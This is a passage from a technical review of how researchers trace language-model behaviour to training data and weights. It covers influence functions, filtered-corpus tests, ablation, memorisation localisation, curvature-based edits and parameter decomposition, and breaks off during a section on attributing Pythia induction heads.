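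The advantage over comparing gradients was small here, and it disappeared when Ruis and colleagues removed 1,000 examples. It was much larger for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Removing the 300 examples with the highest influence scores raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 23.05, compared with 22.45 when they chose examples by comparing gradients and 22.15 when they chose at random. They suggest that curvature matters more after longer training, since GPT-2 went through its data three times and the larger model only once.

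These tests concern fine-tuning, where a few hundred examples can be a noticeable share of the data. Ruis and colleagues did not retrain to check their pretraining results, because even a test on part of the pretraining data would have been extremely expensive.

### Whether influential texts contain the answer

For pretraining data, Ruis and colleagues instead examined the texts themselves. They scored 5 million 512-token documents for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. The researchers attribute the lower figure to more obscure questions, such as the year a particular library opened.

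For the mathematical questions, the top 500 documents contained the answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search found answers to individual steps in documents ranked outside the top 500, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

Many of the influential documents showed how to do the calculation. For questions asking for the slope of a line between two points, the 100 most influential documents included code or a formula for slopes in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger. A document that scored highly for one slope question also tended to score highly for others with different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but gave the answer in the prompt. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from these documents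 and were not looking up stored answers.

If Ruis and colleagues had counted only documents containing the answer, the scores would have failed almost completely on mathematics. A retrieval test depends on an assumption about what kind of text teaches the behaviour, and here the obvious assumption, that the text contains the answer, was probably wrong. They acknowledge that the most important texts may instead be rare and missing from their sample, but they consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. Like Grosse and colleagues, they held the attention weights fixed.

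Their models had been through fine-tuning, which complicates the link to pretraining. They took each query's gradient from the fine-tuned model and each document's gradient from the pretrained one, and made no correction for the fine-tuning data. Bao and colleagues' formula for fine-tuned models includes that correction. Up to a constant factor, the score is

$$-\nabla f(\theta^{\text{ft}})^{\top}\,(G_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,(G_{\text{pt}}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

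where "pt" marks the pretrained model, "ft" marks the fine-tuned one, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the assumed pull towards the pretrained weights. The factor containing $G_{\text{ft}}$ determines how much of a pretraining example's shift in the weights survives fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, the surviving fraction is $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ is 1, all of the shift survives where the fine-tuning loss is flat, but only a tenth survives where $h$ is 9, because the fine-tuning data largely determine the weights in that direction.

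Bao and colleagues checked two pairs of models and found that fine-tuning had moved the weights by at most 8 percent of their overall size. This supports the assumption that the weights stay close to their values before fine-tuning, but not the assumption that a uniform pull keeps them there.

They then used a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters to test whether the scores could find sentences stating the fact that a question asked about. With very light damping, the two-stage formula did better than both the ordinary one and BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. With heavier damping, the influence methods performed much like a plain comparison of gradients. Even the best results were far from perfect.

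In one example, a model with 3 billion parameters answered that the fortune cookie originated in China. The most influential Wikipedia article contradicts this answer, explaining that fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition and describing a similar cookie made in Kyoto. The article is on the right topic, but this is less impressive than it looks because the method considers only texts that a separate program has already judged similar in meaning to the query.

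### A test with filtered corpora

These retrieval tests did not establish that the model learned the answer from the texts containing it. To address this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence they could find that had it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, then tested both on pairs of sentences that differed only in the property. They kept the pairs where the first model preferred the correct sentence and the second did not. For those pairs, the first model plausibly learned the distinction from the removed sentences.

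The models used GPT-2's design, had 125 or 356 million parameters, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each pair, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked 5 million training sentences by influence contrast, a sentence's influence on the correct member minus its influence on the incorrect one. They measured precision in the top ten, the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property.

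They compared three influence methods. One compares gradients directly, TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients, and K-FAC is the version of EK-FAC without corrected eigenvalues. For all three, they used random projections to compress each weight matrix's gradient to a 64-by-64 grid, and they scaled every gradient to the same length. The scores therefore compare only the directions of gradients and do not estimate the size of a sentence's effect. Unlike Grosse and colleagues, they included the attention weights.

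The results for the largest corpus were as follows, with all figures in percent:

| Property | Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Precision, gradient comparison | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
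| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Binding reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods for every construction, but its precision ranged from 86 percent for existential "there" to 30 percent for binding reflexives. BM25 scored 100 percent on binding reflexives, matched K-FAC on wh-islands, and did worse than K-FAC on the other two constructions. The researchers had identified reflexives by searching for the words themselves, so a keyword search for "himself" was almost certain to find them.

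The facts were relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, limited to those whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences. Precision was at most 35 percent for a model trained on a general corpus and 26 percent for one trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. These figures are far above chance, since few of the 5 million sentences mention both names in a given fact.

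Sindlinger and colleagues also examined the high-ranking sentences that lacked the property and found that most were related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, for example, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Some sentences ranked highly for a negative polarity item because they contained an ordinary negation. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 percent mentioned both. Sentences without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 percent, and some of these also mentioned a name. The researchers blame the scaling of gradients to equal length, which gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

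A sentence that mentions only Paris may have made "Paris" a more likely answer to questions about capitals. It counts as a miss in the test, though only retraining without such sentences would show whether its score was wrong. Precision also cannot establish which method's ranking is right. On a small set of queries, the researchers compared their compressed scores with scores from a procedure like Grosse and colleagues'. The rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.75, yet precision differed by at most 6 percentage points.

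It is also somewhat uncertain which queries depended on the removed sentences. In the general corpus, the full model correctly answered 52 facts that the filtered model missed, but the filtered model correctly answered 30 that the full model missed. Those 30 are unexpected, because removing one fact should not help a model learn another. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the removal can eliminate a competing answer, for example when the model no longer gives Warsaw as the Czech capital. Differences between training runs are another likely cause, especially since they trained only one model for each condition. Some of the 52 facts may therefore have been lost by chance, which would make low precision on them unsurprising. The filters were also imperfect, and in a hand-checked sample, only 62 percent of the sentences that the wh-island filter selected had the construction.

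Precision was usually higher for queries where the filtering had changed the model's preference than for other queries, so the influence scores reflect something about learning beyond shared words. The gap was small for binding reflexives and wh-islands. For reflexives and polarity items, the ranking also depended heavily on having the incorrect sentence for comparison, which someone investigating an ordinary output would have to construct.

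### What a high score supports

Suppose the Tarnholm sentence ranks first for the query about the village's river. If the score is a full influence score, researchers can reasonably say that fitting the sentence slightly better would probably make the finished model more likely to answer "Wexe". If they scaled the gradients to equal length, they can claim only that the sentence pushes the weights in an unusually helpful direction, and the effect could be tiny.

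Neither score establishes that the model answers "Wexe" because of this sentence. Establishing that requires retraining the model without the sentence, enough times to separate its effect from chance, which may be impractical for a single sentence. A claim about the few hundred highest-scoring texts is easier to test, and the fine-tuning experiments give some reason to expect it to hold. Researchers should compare the effect of removing those texts with the effects of removing random texts and of removing the texts that a keyword search ranks highest. Until someone has done this for the behaviour in question, the pretraining texts listed as influential are only candidate causes of it.

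## Finding the weights a behaviour depends on

Researchers look for the weights that a model uses to produce a behaviour by studying the trained model, mostly through ablation. An influence score does not identify these weights.

### Removing weights and measuring the loss

To ablate weights, researchers choose which weights to remove, what to put in their place, and what to compare the result with. They usually remove all the weights of an attention head or a neuron, or a chosen pattern of weights within a matrix, because removing a single weight among millions seldom has a measurable effect.

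The usual replacement value is zero, but this does not always switch a component off. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) points out that a head with no active query and key weights spreads its attention equally over every position it can read, so it still moves information. Replacing the head's output with its average keeps any constant signal that later layers depend on and removes only what the head contributes for the particular text. In a fine-tuned model, researchers can also restore the pretrained values, which removes only what fine-tuning added.

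Researchers then measure the behaviour before and after zeroing the chosen weights, and repeat the measurement with random sets of the same number of weights from the same layers. For example, zeroing 1,000 chosen weights might lower the log-probability of "Wexe" in the Tarnholm example by 4. If zeroing random sets lowers it by 3, or if the model can no longer name any river after the chosen weights are zeroed, those weights are not very specific to Tarnholm.

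A small loss can be misleading too, because the model may have more than one way of doing the job. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, built a toy model with two attention layers that had to copy a number from one position to the next. During training they randomly switched off one layer or the other, so each learned to do the whole task alone. Anyone who ablated the layers one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Ablating components in pairs would reveal the redundancy, but a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and testing them all would still miss cases where a third component can do the same job.

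Removing one component can also change what the others do. When researchers remove an earlier layer, later layers sometimes partly restore the output, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect in 2023. The measured effect of the removal is then smaller than the component's contribution to the intact model.

### A gradient shortcut

Ablating every candidate separately requires a new run of the model each time. Gradients give an estimate for all the weights at once. For a small change $\Delta w$ in one weight, the output $f$ changes approximately in proportion to its slope:

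$$f(w+\Delta w) - f(w) \approx \Delta w\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}$$

Zeroing the weight means setting $\Delta w = -w$, so the estimated effect is

$$-w\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}.$$

In the basic form of parameter attribution, a single backward pass through the model gives the derivative $\partial f/\partial w$ for every weight. Researchers multiply each derivative by the weight's value to get its credit for the output, then add up the credits within a head or layer to get that component's total.

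The estimate treats the output as a straight line between the weight's current value and zero. If the output actually follows an S-shaped logistic curve, $f = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, and $w$ is 10, then zeroing the weight lowers the output from 0.99995 to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at 10, with a slope of about 0.000045, so the estimate predicts a drop of 0.00045, roughly 1,100 times too small. The same problem occurs in attention heads that put nearly all their attention on one position. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) notes that gradients passing through such a head systematically underestimate the effect of an ablation.

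Weights that work together cause a different error. If the output is the product of two weights, 2 and 3, zeroing either one removes the entire output of 6. The shortcut correctly gives 6 for each weight, but these scores add up to 12, while zeroing both weights removes only 6. Attribution is therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist of weights, which researchers then check by ablation.

### Why ablation and influence can disagree

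Parameter attribution and influence functions both begin with the gradient of the output. Attribution multiplies each weight's slope by the weight itself, and influence multiplies it by the shift that a training example would cause:

$$\text{ablation: } -w_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_k} \qquad\qquad \text{influence: } \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_k}\,\frac{dw_k}{d\epsilon}$$

The two-weight model from the derivation of influence scores shows how far apart these can be. Its weights are 3 and 0.5, and both inputs are 1 on the query, so the output is 3.5. The shortcut is exact because the model is linear.

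| Weight | Value | Output lost when zeroed | Share of output | Influence of the example | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 3 | 3 | 86% | 0.1 | 9% |
| $w_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14% | 1 | 91% |

Both calculations are correct. The model relies mainly on $w_1$, but the rest of the training data constrain that weight tightly, so emphasising this example more would mostly change $w_2$. Ablation could therefore show that $w_1$ matters, and retraining could show that the example matters, even though most of the example's estimated effect comes through $w_2$.

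### How credit depends on the coordinates

These percentages depend on describing the model by $w_1$ and $w_2$. The same model can be described equally well by their sum, $u = w_1 + w_2 = 3.5$, and their difference, $v = w_1 - w_2 = 2.5$, because every setting of $w_1$ and $w_2$ corresponds to exactly one setting of $u$ and $v$. The output on this query is $u$, so zeroing $u$ while keeping $v$ removes the whole output, and zeroing $v$ while keeping $u$ changes nothing. The training example also affects this output only through $u$, which shifts at a rate of $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$. Ablation and influence therefore agree under this description, although the totals of 3.5 and 1.1 are the same as before.

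Large models have a similar freedom. An attention head decides how strongly the position with activations $x$ attends to the one with activations $y$ by calculating

$$(W_Q x)^{\top}(W_K y),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are its query and key matrices. Rotating the outputs of both matrices in the same way changes nearly all the individual weights and leaves this number as it was. (Many current models apply position-dependent rotations between the two steps, which removes some of this freedom.) Vigouroux and Sharkey describe such joint rotations as a likely reason why the directions they recovered from query and key matrices varied more between runs than those from other matrices.

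A statement such as "this weight is responsible for 20 percent of the output" is therefore incomplete without a reason for using individual weights as the coordinates. They are convenient because computers store models that way, but the model's computation may not divide the same way. Much of the recent work is on finding better directions in which to divide the weights.

### Locating memorised text

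Memorised passages are a natural test case because researchers can easily check whether a model recites a passage and already know the training text it came from. They can therefore concentrate on finding the weights that the recitation depends on.

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages. They compared these with 12,422 passages for which it got at most the first 10 of those tokens right. In the lower layers, the gradients were larger for the memorised passages.

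To find the relevant weights, they defined an objective that made the memorised continuations less likely and penalised any change to the predictions on other passages. They selected the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients for this objective and trained only those for ten steps. The model forgot more of the memorised text, and changed less on other text, than when they trained all its weights. Training a random 0.1 percent did not work, which supports the selection. However, they did not multiply the gradients by the weights' values, so the gradients show where a small change would have the greatest effect. A weight that is already zero can have a large gradient, even though ablating it would do nothing. The experiment found the weights where forgetting was easiest, which may not be the ones that store the text.

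One attention head in a low layer stood out. It attended mainly to rare, distinctive words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", and replacing these words often disrupted the recitation. In one passage, "email" appeared about 20 tokens before the recited part, and replacing it with a random token made the model go wrong 45 tokens earlier.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) tested several localisation methods on two benchmarks. In the first, they wrote new information into a small, chosen set of weights, leaving all others unchanged, and checked whether the methods could find the weights they had changed. In the second, they removed the neurons a method identified and measured how much of a memorised passage the model lost. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could identify neurons that contributed to memorisation, but removing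 these neurons often disrupted the model's memory of other passages too.

Researchers also cannot work out where to edit a fact just by locating it. Hase and colleagues (2023) examined causal tracing, in which researchers scramble the subject of a sentence, restore the model's original activity at one layer, and check whether the correct answer returns. The layers where this worked best gave almost no indication of which layers were best to edit. Christensen and Smith summarise the finding as showing that people can edit a fact in a place where the network does not store it.

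The residual stream helps explain this. Suppose an MLP layer low in the network adds the river name "Wexe" to the stream whenever it processes the name Tarnholm. An editor could leave that layer alone and change a higher one so that it adds a different river more strongly. The model would then give the new answer even though the old fact was still in its weights. A successful edit therefore shows that the chosen weights can control the answer, but it is poor evidence that the original training sentence changed those weights.

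### Separating memorised text by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, divided weight matrices along directions of high and low curvature, averaged over a dataset. They expected memorised text to depend on the low-curvature directions. The loss on a single memorised passage curves sharply, because a slight change to the relevant weights disrupts exact recitation. But each passage has its own sharp directions, so their curvature is low when averaged over the whole dataset, while the mechanisms that many texts share have high average curvature. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in a million and zero for the rest has an average curvature of 0.0001, whereas a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1.

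Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature with K-FAC, using about 20 million tokens of text. For a weight matrix $W$, K-FAC provides output patterns $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$ and input patterns $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$. The amount of $W$ that lies along each pairing, and the curvature of that pairing, are

$$C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j, \qquad \Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i\mu_j.$$

They ranked the pairings by curvature, kept the highest until these accounted for a set fraction of the total, and zeroed the rest. If a matrix had four pairings with curvatures of 50, 30, 15 and 5 and the fraction was 60 percent, they would keep the first two. The edited matrix is the sum of the pairings in the retained set $S$:

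$$W' = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$$

This is ordinary weight ablation in curvature coordinates instead of on individual weights. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, they applied it to two of the three MLP matrices in each of three adjacent layers and kept 60 percent of the curvature. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, and with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD splits a matrix into directions ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along them, and the SVD edit removes the weakest directions. They tested on passages that had not been used to train BalancedSubnet or to choose the settings.

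| Edit | Pretraining passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Low-curvature directions removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Weakest SVD directions removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Removing low-curvature directions suppressed quotations that were not used to design the edit, so the edit affected something shared by many memorised texts. But the SVD edit did nearly as well without using curvature. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 27.7 percent of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6 percent after the SVD edit.

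An experiment with an image classifier gives more direct evidence about known training examples. Merullo and colleagues assigned random labels to 10 percent of the training images, so the model could learn those labels only by memorising them. Before the edit, the model gave the wrong, memorised label for 81.6 percent of these images. After the edit, it gave the memorised label for 3.5 percent and the true label for 66.5 percent. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

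The edit weakened some of the language model's other abilities. Its scores were 95 to 106 percent of the original on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on questions that came with a source text, but only 74 to 86 percent on recalling facts from memory and 66 to 74 percent on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall fell most for rarer kinds of facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

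Merullo and colleagues do not know whether arithmetic gets worse because the model has memorised sums or because it uses precise mechanisms that few other tasks need. They also expect that further training could restore some of the memorised text.

The results fit the influence formula. Because the formula divides by curvature, a single example should shift the weights most along flat directions. Texts that share little with the rest of the data would then change the weights mostly in those directions. This is an inference, because Merullo and colleagues separated memorised text in bulk and did not determine which directions stored which passage.

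### Decomposing the weights into components

Curvature provides a fixed set of directions, which need not match the mechanisms the model uses. In parameter decomposition, researchers instead train a set of components to divide the weights in a useful way. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed the approach, reasoning that training writes a model's mechanisms into its weights and that a mechanism may be spread over several neurons, heads or layers. They set three requirements:

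- Faithfulness: the components add up to the model's original weights.
- Minimality: on any given input, a few components are enough to reproduce the model's output.
- Simplicity: each component involves as few layers, and as few directions within each layer, as possible.

The requirements of faithfulness, minimality and simplicity work only in combination. Without simplicity, the whole network could be treated as one component, and without minimality, every weight could be its own component.

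Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts with a set of components, each as large as the network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts them so that the output matches the original. Other penalties push the components to add up to the original weights and to become simpler. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. The method recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

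Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition did not scale well. Storing many components the size of the network takes too much memory, the user must guess in advance how many should be active, and the gradient estimates are often inaccurate. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these components with subcomponents, each confined to one weight matrix. A subcomponent is the outer product of two vectors, $U_c V_c^{\top}$. It reads the direction $V_c$ from the incoming activations and writes along the direction $U_c$.

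They also replaced the gradient estimates with ablations. A small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on each input. The computer then draws a random multiplier for each subcomponent and rebuilds the matrix:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top}, \qquad m_c \text{ drawn uniformly from } [g_c,\,1]$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 may be scaled anywhere from fully off to fully on. Training adjusts the subcomponents and their predicted importances to keep the model's output the same under any allowed scaling, while a penalty pushes every importance towards zero. Because the multipliers vary independently, the procedure tests many partial and combined ablations. For example, if two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one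 alters it, so both must count as important. The method recovered the mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

Christensen and Smith extended the decomposition to small transformers. They trained a two-layer model with one attention head per layer on a task that required an induction circuit. The decomposition recovered the expected two steps, using one subcomponent for each matrix they decomposed except the one that carries the identity of the token to be copied. That matrix needed 11 because the head has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

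Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing directions in the first MLP layer for one athlete sharply lowered the probability of his correct sport, with little effect on the other athlete's. After the edit for Woods, the model could still name him when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. This parallels the finding by Grosse and colleagues that training sentences had much less influence on queries that reversed their word order. However, nobody has shown that the training sentences that taught the model the Woods fact changed the weights they suppressed.

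### Larger language models

Random ablations rarely find the most damaging combination. Bushnaq et al. (2026) therefore used gradients to search for multipliers that disrupt the output as much as possible, and trained the decomposition to withstand them. This stricter test rules out decompositions that give every input its own made-up component that happens to produce the right answer, because partly switching on the other made-up components would ruin that answer.

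One study decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into subcomponents. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and on average 205 were important at any one position in a text. Many had recognisable roles. In the attention layers, a subcomponent typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a single head is not always the natural unit for tracing a function.

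The original model had a loss of 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents fully on, but 2.94 with only the important ones, a level the original had reached after 12 percent of its pretraining. The decomposition also failed under a longer search for damaging multipliers, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are evidently still important. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320.

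Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the subcomponents were useful for editing by choosing one that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction it wrote to, so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. Even fine-tuning on ten examples did less damage to the surrounding text, but more to text in general. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable task.

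Vigouroux and Sharkey reduced the computation needed by decomposing only the weights that process chosen inputs and leaving the rest in one large remainder. They studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its token embeddings, and chose two lines of Python code that it had memorised, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Ablating the subcomponents specific to these lines erased both completions with almost no effect on other text. When they decomposed the model using only the two lines and no ordinary text, ablating the resulting subcomponents caused large side effects.

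Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in an attention layer and one in an MLP layer. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because many kinds of damage can remove an answer but few would exchange two answers. They tried only this one swap, on pairs they had selected beforehand.

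Redundancy remains a problem for all these methods. If either of two mechanisms can produce the output, the pressure to use as few subcomponents as possible tends to switch one off, so the decomposition omits it. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for this by ablating each subcomponent twice, once in the full model and once in a stripped-down model containing only the important parts. A much larger loss in the stripped-down model suggests that the full model has a backup. They found many missing mechanisms in their copying model, which they had deliberately made redundant. They also found preliminary signs of missing mechanisms in a decomposition for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, but not in the one for the Python lines.

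In models with billions of parameters, researchers have so far decomposed only one matrix at a time. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix in Gemma-2-2B and one in Qwen-3-8B. They tied each weight component to an SAE feature, a direction in the model's activations that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They trained the components to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the whole model's output. They then chose target features, removed the components that most affected those features, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random components.

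In Qwen-3-8B, removing the components for a single target was 6.7 times as selective as removing random components. With Bushnaq and colleagues' method, it was only 0.9 times as selective, which is no better than random. Selectivity was still low in absolute terms with the better method, and the target feature changed only about 5 percent as much as the other features did.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. In one induction head, they found a query component active on names and a key component active on the tokens following names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. They did not find a component in that head for the token after one particular name, such as John, so the decomposition may still be coarser than the model's own structure.

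### From components back to training examples

Nobody appears to have traced a component from one of these decompositions to the training examples that built it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest how someone might begin. A subcomponent is a direction in the space of weights, and so is the training step on an example, so researchers could measure how far the step points along the subcomponent:

$$p_c(z) = -\,U_c^{\top}\,\nabla_W L(z)\,V_c$$

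A positive value would mean that a step on example $z$ strengthens subcomponent $c$. But the subcomponents overlap, so the same part of a step could count towards several of them, and a step can also create something that no existing subcomponent covers. Values computed from the finished model's gradients also share the main limitation of influence scores, because they describe changes near the final weights and not the steps that built the subcomponent.

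The closest published work starts from the training data instead. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, training only a small set of weights added to the attention layers. Rosser calculated the gradient for each pair, scaled it using EK-FAC curvature, and searched for 500 directions, called atoms, that could be combined a few at a time to approximate each gradient. Each atom comes with a list of the training pairs that push the weights along it. The clearest atoms corresponded to kinds of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic. Most were much less clear, and only 43 of the 500 passed a fairly low threshold for similarity among their training pairs.

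Rosser then moved the model's weights along five of the atoms. Moving along one of them raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33 to 94 percent, and moving the other way lowered it to zero. Another atom stopped the model from asking for missing input, which it had done in half of its answers. The increase in bulleted lists is more informative than the two decreases, because a large enough change to the weights in almost any direction can destroy a behaviour.

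These experiments connect groups of training examples to directions in the weights, and those directions to behaviour. But an atom is a direction in which the examples would push the weights, and the trained model may not contain a component along that direction. Rosser did not remove anything from the trained model to test whether it already used the atoms to write its lists.

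## Scoring examples by their effect on a single attention head

Rosser started from the training examples, but Chen and colleagues start from a component that researchers have already found. Their method, mechanistic data attribution, takes one attention head and a test of how well it performs its function, then ranks training texts by how much each would improve the test result by changing that head's weights. They applied it to both heads of the induction circuit in the four smallest versions of Pythia, a family of open models with published training data.

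### Choosing a head and a stretch of training

The procedure begins with a monitoring metric that measures how far a head has developed. For induction heads, this is the prefix-matching score from Olsson and colleagues. Chen and colleagues generate a random string of 8 to 20 tokens, write it twice, and measure how strongly each token in the second copy attends to the token after its match in the first, then average the result over 100 strings. For previous-token heads, the metric is the average attention from each token to the one just before it.

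To check that the head also affects the output, they zeroed it and measured how much the logit (raw score) of the correct next token fell on strings of the form "A B C … A B", where the correct token is C. In Pythia-14M, this drop grew over the same training steps as the head's prefix-matching score.

They use this metric to define the formation window, which opens when the prefix-matching score rises above the early noise level of about 0.1 and closes when the score settles at 0.4 to 0.5. The official Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show this rise clearly, so they retrained the four models with the original settings and saved checkpoints more often. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

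| Model | Induction head | Training steps covered | Sequences scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Layer 3, head 3 | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 |
| Pythia-31M | Layer 4, head 3 | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 |
| Pythia-70M | Layer 4, head 3 | 0–999 | 1,024,000 |
| Pythia-160M | Layer 5, head 10 | 0–799 | 819,200 |

They scored every training sequence from these steps, because a random sample might miss rare but important texts. For the three larger models they began at step 0, so the ranking includes texts from before the head started to form.

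### The formula and the algorithm

The score is the influence function with two substitutions. A probe function, which is a differentiable test of the head, replaces the log-probability of a query's completion, and the gradients and curvature cover only the head's weights:

$$I_h(z) = -\nabla_h f_{\text{probe}}(\theta)^{\top}\,\hat H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_h L(z,\theta)$$

The subscript $h$ marks the part belonging to the chosen head, and $\hat H_h$ is the EK-FAC estimate of the curvature there. The algorithm has five steps:

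1. Estimate the curvature of the head's weights from a subset of the training data.
2. Run the model on artificial probe sequences and calculate the gradient of the probe with respect to the head's weights.
3. Multiply this gradient by the inverse curvature. The result is a single vector that serves for all the training texts.
4. For each training sequence, calculate the gradient of the ordinary training loss for the same weights, take its dot product with the vector, and reverse the sign.
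5. Sort the sequences by score.

A positive score means that fitting the text slightly better would improve the head's performance on the probe.

In Pythia-14M, a single attention head contains about 0.1 percent of the model's weights. The residual stream has 128 numbers at each position and each layer has four heads, so each head works with 32 numbers at a time. Its query, key, value and output matrices have 4,096 weights each, or 16,384 in total. The rest of the network still affects the score, because the loss gradient reaches the head through all the later layers, but the formula holds the other weights fixed.

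### Probes for the two heads

A previous-token head should attend to the preceding position whatever the tokens are. Its probe is the average attention to that position over $M$ random sequences of length $T$:

$$f_{\text{prev}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} A_{t,t-1}(x^{(m)})$$

Here $A_{t,t-1}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $t-1$. Random text has no regularity in its words that could guide the head, so only position can. Since attention depends only on the query and key matrices, Chen and colleagues use only those two matrices to score texts.

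For an induction head they use all four matrices, because the head must both find the right token and copy it. The probe sequences contain a random token A followed by B and end with A again, so the correct continuation is B. The probe measures the head's direct contribution to the logit of B. Because the residual stream is a sum, this contribution is roughly

$$f_{\text{ind}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} u_{B}^{\top}\,o_h(x^{(m)}),$$

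where $o_h$ is what the head adds to the stream at the last position and $u_B$ is the direction that the model's output layer reads to score B. (The exact value also depends on a rescaling just before the output.)

Their derivation gives a different objective, the whole model's log-probability of B. The choice between this and the head's direct contribution matters when several heads can copy. The slope of a log-probability with respect to its logit is one minus the probability. If other heads have raised the probability of B to 0.95, the slope is 0.05, and the chosen head's gradient shrinks with it. The direct contribution avoids this problem but omits the head's effects through later layers.

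### Curvature blocks for the four matrices

EK-FAC normally gives each weight matrix its own block. This would be a poor approximation for the query and key matrices, because the head multiplies their outputs to compute attention scores.

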